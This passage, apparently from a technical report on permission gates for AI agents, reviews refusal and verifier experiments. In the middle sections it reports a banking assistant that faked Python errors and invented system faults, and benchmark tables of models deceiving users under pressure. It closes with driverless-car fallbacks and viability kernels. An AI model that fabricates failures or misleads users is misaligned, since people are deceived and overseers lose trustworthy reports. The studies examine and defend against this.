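The same language model played every role within a run. When the verifier rejected a proposal, the agent received the criticism and could revise the proposal. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through, so this gate failed open. Three repetitions of every combination gave 2,970 runs.

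| Model and tasks | Tasks completed, no verifier | Tasks completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier made little difference to the number of tasks completed, but it made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, an increase called the "verifier tax".

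Safe completion stayed rare largely because the models used made-up customer or order identifiers. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 94 percent of its retail runs. Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94 percent of that model's unsafe retail proposals. The verifier rejected far too few proposals for both figures to cover the same violations, so the interception rate probably leaves out many of the made-up identifiers.

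Sah and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it completes the task after at least one block. They give recovery rates from 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks down to almost zero on complex retail tasks. These rates are less striking when one considers how rarely the models completed a task without a verifier. A comparison among the 1,980 runs that had a verifier is more informative:

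| What happened during the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Runs with a rejection but no tool error did slightly worse than runs with neither. Runs with both did much worse, and their drop of 13.6 percentage points is larger than the two separate drops combined. Sah and colleagues suggest that tool errors use up turns and disturb the agent's reasoning, which makes later rejections more likely. This would be a refusal cascade within one agent, but the comparison does not adjust for task difficulty, and difficult tasks may cause more errors and more rejections.

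Long series of rejections were rare. More than 95 percent of the 2,414 series consisted of a single rejection, and only 28 runs had three in a row within one turn. In those 28 runs, the verifier gave the same reason each time. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if three rejections had ended the run, only one successful run was lost.

Forced termination therefore barely reduced task success in this experiment, whereas it ended nearly half the runs in the example based on Gu and Zhu's model. The experiment is still only weak evidence for a limit of three. The runs that continued did so because the verifier let the rejected call through, not because the agent had more attempts. Sah and colleagues argue that five or ten attempts would not have helped, since the reason for rejection never changed, but they did not test this. The agents also failed most of their tasks regardless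 of termination, so it could prevent only a few successes.

Other gates have raised task success or consistency in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the airline test of Zhang, Kweon and Han, and NOMOS. These gates applied rules in code to proposals from larger models, whereas in *The Verifier Tax* a small language model judged its own proposals. Refusal may therefore matter less than whether the gate's decisions are correct and whether the agent can use its responses.

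### Refusals that come with advice

Claude Code often gives Claude little more than the name of the rule that blocked its call, such as "Data Exfiltration". *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that gives the agent more information. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy specifies which sequences of calls the agent may make and with which arguments, and the agent can read it from the start. If the gate refuses a call, it returns the argument that failed, the condition it failed, and that condition's source code. Gu and Zhu, by contrast, assume that the agent does not know what the gate would permit.

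Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks with more than 600 tools. With the model Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gate blocked 2.16 calls per task on average, and the agent resolved 84 percent of the blocks within one retry. Its success rate was within 4 percent of the rate without a policy. On 20 of these tasks, four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 5, did slightly better with the policy. It ran out of turns on one task without a policy, but the policy kept it to an approach that solved the task. On the full benchmark, the agent needed about 20 percent fewer model calls with Sapien on tasks it solved both with and without it.

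Recovery was much less common on AgentDojo, where the tasks are short. The gate blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and the agent followed only 17 of these blocks (31 percent) with a permitted call. Of the 20 tasks with a block, 11 failed. Tiffany and colleagues explain that most of these blocks stopped the one call that would make the change the user wanted, such as an update to a scheduled payment. The agent had no other way to make the change, so it repeated the call or gave up.

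Some of these dead ends come from writing the policy before anyone has seen the data. For example, a policy might require the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, when the database lists it as "London Luxury". The gate then refuses the correct call every time. The agent can see what is wrong from the refusal message, but it cannot change the policy. A user could correct the name, but in an unattended run the task fails.

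The experiments do not show how much the advice itself contributed, because Tiffany and colleagues did not test the same policies without it and their models were newer than those in *The Verifier Tax*. They also tested a simpler gate that had only a list of permitted tools for each task, which suggests what can happen when an agent can't find a permitted way to continue. If the list left out a tool that the agent believed it needed, the agent on Toolathlon sometimes kept trying until it reached a limit of 200 retries. On AgentDojo, the agents had the list in their instructions and stopped instead of calling an unlisted tool, so the gate blocked only one call across all four models. Knowing the rules prevented refusals there, but an agent that stops early still leaves its task unfinished.

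### Refusals across several agents

None of these experiments measured whether refusals spread from one agent to another. Gu and Zhu's retry model has a single agent, and Sah et al. and Tiffany et al. counted refusals within individual runs.

Such a spread is possible in principle. Claude can hand part of a task to a subagent, and the classifier reviews that subtask before the subagent starts. It also reviews messages between agents. A block at either point could leave another agent without a result it needs, and that agent might then make a call that the gate also refuses. Shared budgets could have a similar effect, for example when a pending approval reserves credits. These are only inferences from how the systems work, and they don't show how often such a spread happens.

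### Whether termination counts as a permitted action

Ending a run is a simple way to guarantee that an agent doesn't stay stuck forever. A terminated agent makes no further calls, so it cannot break a rule that only forbids actions. Termination also limits how long an agent can keep making proposals that the gate will never accept.

Termination adds protection when the gate makes mistakes. Anthropic describes its limit on refusals as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. At the launch version's miss rate of 17 percent, an agent that made three dangerous attempts would have a 43 percent chance of getting at least one past the classifier, rising to 98 percent with 20 attempts. These figures assume that the classifier's errors are independent. They probably are not, since the classifier is likely to treat similar calls alike, so the true chances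 may be lower. A gate with exact rules does not need this backstop, because it gives the same correct answer however many times the agent tries.

The main argument against counting termination as a permitted action is that it may leave work half done. Suppose a coding agent is moving customer records to a new database, and the run ends after the agent switches off the old one but before it copies the last records. Every action was permitted, and so was stopping, but the company now has no working database. Stopping can also break a rule that sets a deadline, such as the one for isolating an infected machine. A terminated agent also has no further turn to report what it left unfinished.

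The surrounding software carries out termination, much as a forcing supervisor can force an abort. Termination is therefore not formally an action of the agent, so it cannot satisfy useful-move, which requires the agent to have a permitted action other than idling. It can count as an end state, in which case nonblocking may hold even though the agent never completes a task. Gu and Zhu accept some end states of this kind, but they assign each end state a cost, which might be zero for a completed task and positive for an abort. The gate that minimises total cost then avoids paths that are likely to end in an abort, if the alternatives have low enough costs.

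With Claude Code's change for non-interactive runs, repeated refusals are no longer guaranteed to end the run. Claude can still find another permitted way to finish, or stop by itself and report what is missing. But a run with no useful action left can also keep getting refusals, so the developer needs a separate limit on time or cost.

A designer who keeps forced termination can make it a real fallback by ensuring that the agent can stop safely at any point. A coding agent could make all its changes on a separate branch and merge them in one final step, so ending the run before then leaves the main version untouched. The database agent could keep the old database running until it has copied and checked every record. If a step cannot be made safe to interrupt, the software should postpone termination until the agent has completed or undone it, and the progress proof has to show that the gate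 still permits the agent to do one or the other.

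## A bank assistant with no truthful answer left

When a gate blocks every useful tool call, an agent can usually still write to the user. Most gates do not check these messages, and a progress proof usually treats the reply as an idle action with no outside effect. Treating it this way is reasonable if the reply is "I can't do that", but the developer's other instructions may forbid the agent from saying so.

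Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied a banking assistant in this position in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*. Their work at J.P. Morgan began with a chance observation of an assistant running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The assistant was told to release billing data only after checking a one-time password, to stay in character, never to reveal its rules and always to try to help. A tester kept demanding the data without giving the password, and finally wrote that the connection to the language model would die if the assistant did not comply. The assistant replied with a Python error message, then with two more when the tester pressed it. When the tester offered a password, the assistant went back to normal.

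Rodríguez and colleagues report that the system had no such error. The memory addresses in the printed messages also contain the letter w, which is not a hexadecimal digit, so they do not look like real software output.

### Closing the exits one at a time

To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers put the assistant under a finite-state controller, which lists the system's states and the permitted transitions between them. They deleted the transition from the starting state to the billing records, so no sequence of permitted actions could give the customer a balance. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer, in one role a retired man who held the assistant to its promises and in another a software engineer who asked for technical details. The instructions for the customer model never mentioned system errors or timeouts, so that the assistant would not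 pick up the idea from the customer.

Nine pressure levels then changed the assistant's situation step by step, each adding to the ones before.

| Level | What changes | Way out that this closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the controller's restriction applies | none |
| 1 | The prompt threatens to decommission the assistant | none |
| 2 | The prompt permits "plausible explanations" | none |
| 3 | The prompt hints at inventing excuses | none |
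| 4 | A compliance display warns of violations | revealing data that is in the prompt |
| 5 | The billing data disappears, and software detects breaks in character | saying that it is only an AI |
| 6 | The prompt describes the assistant as unfamiliar with the bank's policies | citing a policy |
| 7 | The prompt forbids retractions and gives examples of excuses | taking back an earlier claim |
| 8 | The customer presents evidence against the excuses | none |

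At levels 0 to 3, the assistant invented no system faults in 360 turns, but it did not always follow its instructions. It revealed data from its prompt 62 times, broke character 26 times, and also sent customers to other departments. Rodríguez and colleagues count all of these as honest exits. They count no fabrication in 60 turns at level 4, although the assistant cited "audit restrictions" that its prompt did not mention.

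The assistant first clearly invented details at level 5. The prompt said only that the customer's records were still loading, but the assistant told the customer about a delayed hand-off between the records system and a "billing module". At level 7, the prompt included fragments of error messages, which the assistant completed into a "502 Gateway Timeout" that it said was on its screen. It never again imitated a full crash.

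Eight longer sessions of 60 turns each tested how consistent the behaviour was.

| | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fabrication | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Fabricated turns | 14 of 240 | 71 of 240 |
| Turn of the first fabrication | 25 to 32 | 11 to 17 |

None of these four sessions at level 5 contained a fabrication in its first 24 turns, so a short test could miss the problem. In a separate run at that level, however, the first fabrication came at turn 12.

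In six further trials, Rodríguez and colleagues gave the assistant the correct balance partway through. At level 5, it passed on the figures when they arrived at turn 5, before it had invented anything. At turn 10, after one fabrication, it acknowledged the data but still claimed there were system problems. At turns 15 and 20 it ignored the data, as it did in both trials at level 7. The researchers suggest that fabrication reinforces itself, because using the data would mean admitting earlier falsehoods. But each condition had only one trial, and the level 7 prompt forbade retractions, so the assistant was partly following instructions when it ignored the data there.

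### Safe and deadlock-free on paper

No session violated the controller's rules. The 62 leaks were not violations because the data came from the prompt and the controller governed only transitions. It did not check what the assistant said, so a false statement could not break any of its rules.

The assistant was also deadlock-free, because it could always reply. A check for useful-move would have found the deleted transition, but not whether the remaining replies could be true. Ray's model of gates would not detect this either, because it deletes idle actions from the record before looking for violations. Yet a customer may act on a false reply, for example by waiting for a system to recover when nothing is wrong. In an unattended run, the agent's final report may be the only account of what happened, so stopping and leaving a report works as a fallback only if the report is true.

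The underlying fault is a set of *jointly unsatisfiable* instructions, meaning that in a given state no reply satisfies all of them, with truthfulness counted as one of the instructions. The agent then has to break at least one. In the bank experiment, software checked for data leaks and breaks in character but not for false statements, so lying was the violation least likely to trigger an alert.

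Rodríguez and colleagues say that fabrication was the only response that satisfied every constraint at level 7, but they did not prove it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) is stricter and requires a logical proof that each set of test instructions is impossible to satisfy. One set asks for three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. The conflict in the bank's instructions is less clear. At level 5, the assistant could still have cited a real restriction or taken back a claim, and even at level 7 the detector found no fabrication in 169 of the 240 turns.

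The prompts also pushed the assistant towards inventing excuses, which matters most at level 7, where the prompt supplied examples. Level 5 is better evidence, although its prompt still included the earlier permission and hints. These were not enough by themselves, since they produced no fabrication at levels 2 and 3. The experiment used only one model, and the bank has not released the code or data. It shows that this failure can happen, but its rates are weak evidence about deployed assistants.

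### Tests on newer models

OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its models have generally become better at following its published rules for model behaviour, including those on honesty, since GPT-4o's generation. But models other than GPT-4o also conceal failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found concealed failures in all 11 agents it tested with broken tools or missing files.

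Two sets of tests on 2026 models come closer to the bank's situation. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models software tasks with infeasible or conflicting demands. They counted a reply as deceptive if the model recognised the problem but still presented the demand as achievable. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first confirmed that each model knew what a customer was owed, then had the model act as a customer-service agent for a company that would gain by denying it. In one condition the model had only this business incentive, and in another it was told to deny the customer and give a false explanation.

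The table shows the share of deceptive replies or conversations for six models that both studies tested. The customer-service figures are averages over three levels of customer trust.

| Model | Infeasible demand | Infeasible demand, under pressure | Incentive to deny | Instruction to deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
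| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8% | 60.8% | 35.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 95.8% | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.8% | 96.7% | 37.5% | 85.9% |

Models differ widely, and one that is rarely dishonest in one setting may not be in another. GPT-5.5 never lied to customers in these tests, but it often misrepresented infeasible demands when the user warned of bad consequences. In one case, the user wanted proof that a system had no defects. GPT-5.5 explained that tests could not prove this when it was not under pressure, but when it was, it redefined "zero-defect" as having no open blocking defects within the scope of the tests and concluded that the system qualified.

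GPT-6.1 Sol, a still newer model, did well on a milder test. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examined how models responded to requests for things they had no means to deliver, such as reminders and callbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent of its replies, compared with 45.9 percent for a group of small open models, and in most replies it openly said that it could not do what the user asked. It graded its own replies, so its true failure rate may be higher.

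Unlike the bank experiment, these tests did not remove the truthful options one by one. The models could always answer truthfully, though those instructed to deny had to disobey to do so. The results therefore show how often models deceive when they have a truthful option, but not what the same models would do without one.

### A truthful reply that is always permitted

A developer can remove the conflict by permitting the agent to give one truthful reply, such as "I am not allowed to do this", in every state. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) includes a default of this kind. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, "even if it can't say why", whatever the business deploying it has instructed.

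*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this helps. Sethi and colleagues made a model call a tool that returned nothing usable and checked whether the model reported the failure honestly. With an ordinary prompt, 14.10 percent of replies were dishonest. Telling the model to check the tool's output reduced this to 6.54 percent. Requiring it to write either "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer reduced it to 0.87 percent. This last instruction gave the model a named alternative to answering, which none of the nine agent frameworks they examined did. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is older, but Liu and colleagues found a similar effect on four 2026 models. A reminder to be honest, with explicit permission to refuse, cut deceptive replies to infeasible demands from 63.13 to 17.71 percent, while refusals of harmless requests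 rose from 6.25 to 8.50 percent.

The agent also has to know that its action failed. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the model was never dishonest under the ordinary prompt when the tool returned an explicit error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that agents reported failure honestly in 78 percent of runs where the system denied permission. Adding an honesty clause reduced fabrication in those runs from 15 to 6 percent, but did not help when a tool silently returned incomplete data. A gate that refuses a call should therefore tell the agent so explicitly.

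### Checking that no other rule forbids it

The check is easier if the guaranteed reply is one fixed sentence. The sentence must be true wherever the agent may use it. "I am not allowed to do this" is true when a gate has refused, but false when a server is down. "I can't do this here, and I haven't done it" covers both cases. The developer then compares that sentence with every instruction in turn. For the bank assistant, the comparison might look like this:

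| Instruction | Does the sentence break it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Release billing data only after verification | No, it contains no data | none needed |
| Stay in character | No, a bank employee could say it | none needed |
| Never reveal the rules | Yes, if admitting to a limit counts as revealing a rule | protect only the details of the rules |
| Always try to help | Yes, if helping means fulfilling every request | count an honest refusal as help |
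| Never take back a claim | Yes, if the assistant has already promised the balance | allow corrections |

The last row shows that the states in this check must include what the agent has already told the customer.

If the sentence complies with every instruction in every reachable state, the assistant can always follow all of its instructions at once. One permitted reply in each state is enough to prove this, so the developer does not have to search through all possible replies. The sentence works like a floor in AutoCedar, which is a request that the finished policy must permit. The developer has to repeat the check whenever an instruction changes. If the instructions are written in prose, a person or a language model has to judge whether the sentence complies with each one, so the result is only as reliable as those judgements.

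Comparing instructions in pairs is not enough to find every conflict. *Arbiter* (2026) describes a tool that looks for conflicts between blocks of a system prompt, including cases where one block requires what another forbids. It found 21 problems of various kinds in Claude Code's prompt, 20 of them detectable without a language model. But three instructions can conflict even if every pair is compatible. Suppose an assistant must answer yes or no, must not say yes and must not say no. It can obey any two of these instructions, but not all three.

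If the instructions are in a formal language, a solver can find such a group. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses *minimal unsatisfiable subsets*, which are sets of constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once, but can be if any one is removed. The subset shows the developer which instructions to reconsider, but not which of them to relax.

A model that is allowed to give a truthful reply may still not give it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their search results could not answer. When the search tool refused to return results, the rate at which three agents declined to answer rose from 24.4 to 83.7 percent on average. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. An instruction in the prompt worked better for these two, but they still declined only 17.3 percent of the time.

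The surrounding software can instead send the fixed sentence itself after a refusal, much as a supervisor forces an event. This should replace the model's reply, because Sethi and colleagues saw some replies that correctly began with "FAILED" but then gave a false reason. A fixed sentence also reveals less about the rules than a detailed explanation. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that attackers could work out hidden rules by studying an agent's refusals.

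The truthful reply is still an idle action, so it does not satisfy useful-move, and the customer still hasn't been told their balance. In an unattended run, the software also has to record the refusal where a person will later find it, since the agent may have nobody to tell at the time.

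## Driverless cars: certifying a fallback that needs no person

For many software agents, stopping and leaving a truthful report is an acceptable fallback. But a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h has to brake, steer and choose a place to stop by itself. Regulators in Europe and the United States already decide whether companies may put such cars on public roads, so their rules offer a model for certifying that a machine can run unattended.

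### The minimal risk condition

EU rules for driverless cars come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It defines the *minimal risk condition* as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the way the car gets there. The driving software has to perform this manoeuvre in four situations:

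- The car reaches the edge of its *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions it is built for, such as an area, a time of day or a kind of weather.
- A failure prevents the software from driving.
- The car has had an accident.
- A passenger asks the car to stop.

The car must stop in "the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure.

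The car can reach this condition without help but may need help to leave it. It can drive on only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A remote operator may not drive the car, but may confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while stationary. A car can therefore meet the EU rules even if it sometimes cannot continue its trip without a person's help.

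The right way to stop depends on the situation. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the software must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Draft Regulation 185, the version for countries that use UN vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

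The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The guidance's examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, would revise the rule on reporting cars that fail to reach the condition. According to the proposal, the UN text does not require manufacturers to report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define such a place. A second SAE proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify in the guidance that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location.

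### What a manufacturer has to show

To get EU approval, a manufacturer submits a file about the driving software. Among other things, the file has to contain:

- the operational design domain
- the strategy for handling failures, including the minimal risk manoeuvre
- the conditions in which the car asks an operator for help
- the normal, critical and failure scenarios that the manufacturer tested, with the methods, the results and their uncertainty
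- a declaration that the software is free of unreasonable safety risks

A risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a human driver in a comparable service. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety over the car's lifetime and must report on how the car performs in use. The software must record every request to a remote operator and every minimal risk manoeuvre, so the records would show how often a car depended on a person.

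The EU originally limited approval to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set out the technical requirements for lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h while parking, and their design must avoid any negative effect on traffic flow in the parking area.

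The UN rules require similar evidence, including an audited safety management system and monitoring after the cars go on sale. An amendment proposed in June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulation tool they use.

This evidence is weaker than the proofs in earlier sections. The manufacturer argues from tests and analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable and does not have to show that every reachable state has a safe way out. Tests of single cars can also miss a problem that appears only when hundreds of cars need help at once.

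### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed. The car waited for an answer, which normally came quickly.

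The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arrive at the electricity substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
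| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | The city sends firefighters to a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
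| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo notes that the 1,593 stops include some caused by congestion or other drivers, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

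Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, rejected the assistants' advice, or sent more requests than Waymo could manage. Waymo's account supports the last explanation.

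Suppose remote assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 8. These numbers are invented, as Waymo has not published its own. If a power cut raises the rate to 12 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 2 a minute. After half an hour, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. The backlog grows faster if waiting cars cause congestion in which other cars then need help.

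The assistants were at work throughout, so this was not the kind of absence that workflow resiliency covers. Most cars eventually continued, so a proof that every request eventually gets an answer might have been correct for them. Such a proof puts no limit on the delay, so it would have been of little use to the ambulance.

### What the stops did to the city

This could happen without any rule in the cars' software failing. Waiting was the cautious choice for each car, but it shifted the risk to other people. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

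The fallback for a stalled car was to call Waymo's hotline, but the hotline was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and it believes that many incidents went unreported.

Smith had argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, or "floor". In SAE's classification, a level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition without a person, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3.

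Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo has increased training for its hotline staff and now prioritises operational problems by urgency. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has per car.

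The rules for driverless vehicles that California adopted in April 2026 make human help faster but do not remove the need for it. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must be able to respond to emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, give those workers access to manual controls, and report more data on immobilised vehicles. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that companies' plans must explain how emergency workers can remove a vehicle from the road.

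San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

### The viability kernel

Control theory offers a precise way to state that a system always has a safe way to continue. Let *K* be the set of acceptable states, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. The *viability kernel* of *K* contains every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system in *K* forever. It excludes states that are acceptable now but from which every choice of actions eventually leads out of *K*.

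Write *f*(*x*, *u*) for the state that follows when the system is in state *x* and takes action *u*. For a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can compute the kernel as follows:

1. Start with all the states in *K*.
2. Remove every state *x* for which no action *u* makes *f*(*x*, *u*) one of the remaining states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

If outside events also affect the next state, step 2 keeps a state only if it has a single action that works whatever event occurs. The algorithm resembles the one that computed the release agent's supervisor, but it doesn't search for a path to an end state, so a system can stay in the kernel forever without finishing anything.

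### A braking example

Suppose a car is moving at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and can slow down by at most *a*. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If the only requirement is not to hit the obstacle, the viability kernel is the set of states where

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

A car outside this set cannot avoid the collision, because even under full braking it cannot stop in the distance left. A car inside the set can always brake fully, and as it does, the distance left and the distance it needs to stop shrink by the same amount, so it stays inside the set until it stops.

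At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car braking at the EU's target of 4 m/s² needs 225/8 = 28.1 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 20 metres from an obstacle, a gate that checks only the current state would find no violation, because the car has not hit anything yet. But even if the car brakes at 4 m/s² from then on, it will hit the obstacle at about 29 km/h.

A gate can use the kernel to check each action before the car takes it. The table assumes the car chooses a new action every second.

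| Now | Action for the next second | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m away at 15 m/s | speed up by 2 m/s² | 17 m/s | 34 m | 36.1 m | no |
| 50 m away at 15 m/s | keep the same speed | 15 m/s | 35 m | 28.1 m | yes |
| 35 m away at 15 m/s | keep the same speed | 15 m/s | 20 m | 28.1 m | no |
| 35 m away at 15 m/s | brake at 4 m/s² | 11 m/s | 22 m | 15.1 m | yes |

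The gate blocks some actions that look harmless so that it never reaches a point where it has to block every action. For the same reason, the release agent's supervisor sometimes had to stop a rollout from starting.

The result depends on the deceleration and delay assumed in the model. If a wet road halves the possible deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs 56.3 metres to stop, and both starting positions in the table are outside the kernel. If the brakes take half a second to respond, at the original deceleration, the car needs another 7.5 metres, so 35 metres is slightly too close. If the car had to wait ten seconds for a remote assistant to approve the braking, it would travel 150 metres before it began to slow down.

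### When the car may not stand still

A stationary car is always in this kernel, however long it blocks the road, because *K* excludes only collisions. Suppose *K* also excludes staying stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. The next example applies this stricter *K* to a car that may not cross a dark intersection without confirmation.

Once the car is waiting at the intersection, no action guarantees that it will move within two minutes, because the answer may come too late. The algorithm therefore removes the waiting state and then considers the car's approach to the intersection. If the car can turn into a side street and park, the approach state stays in the kernel, and a gate would make the car take that turn. If there is no side street, the algorithm removes the approach state too, so the car should not enter the street.

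A company can avoid this by letting the car treat the intersection as an ordinary four-way stop and cross without confirmation. Waymo's new information about power cuts reduces the number of confirmation requests, but if a car may still have to wait for a person at some intersections, those waiting states remain outside the kernel.

Parking is also a less reliable fallback when many cars need it at once. A kernel computed for one car may depend on a free space in the side street, but other cars may already have filled it. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other, and suggested that a company might have to free them in a particular order. Checking one car at a time would miss this kind of deadlock.

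### Shields and guardrails that can recover

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) applies a similar idea to programs that learn by trial and error. A *shield* is a gate that software computes from a safety rule and a simplified, finite model of the learner's surroundings. The computation treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses an action and the surroundings respond in any way the model allows. It removes states from which the learner could be forced to break the rule. In every remaining state, the learner has at least one action that keeps it safe under every response the model allows.

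The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either way, the shield always has a safe action as long as the system starts in one of the remaining states and behaves as the model allows. On an icy road that the model does not include, the shield may have no safe action.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extend this approach to language-model agents. They argue that refusing can be unsafe, as when an agent refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed. Their guardrail has a *fallback policy*, which replaces a dangerous action with one that leads back towards safety.

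To decide when to intervene, the guardrail needs a measure of how far a state is from failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. The *safety value* of a state is the smallest distance from failure that the system will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failing:

*V*(*x*) = max over policies of (min over time of the distance from failure)

The system can stay safe exactly when *V*(*x*) is at least zero. In the braking example, where the distance from failure is the distance to the obstacle, *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). At 15 m/s, *V* is 6.9 metres for a car 35 metres away and −8.1 metres for a car 20 metres away.

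The same idea applies to a shopping agent that must keep at least €1,000 in an account. Suppose the account holds €1,100, and a subscription the agent took out will renew tonight for €150. A gate that blocks all further purchases will not stop the renewal from breaking the rule. The agent has to cancel the subscription, and a fallback policy could make it do so.

Pandya and colleagues cannot calculate *V* exactly for an agent that sees the world as text, so they train a model to estimate it. They report that in simulated driving, online shopping and driver-assistance tasks, the guardrail detected danger more accurately than existing ones without making the agents worse at their tasks. These test results do not prove that a safe action always exists. The training also averages over what might happen next, whereas a shield must handle every possibility in its model.

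### A robot with two gates

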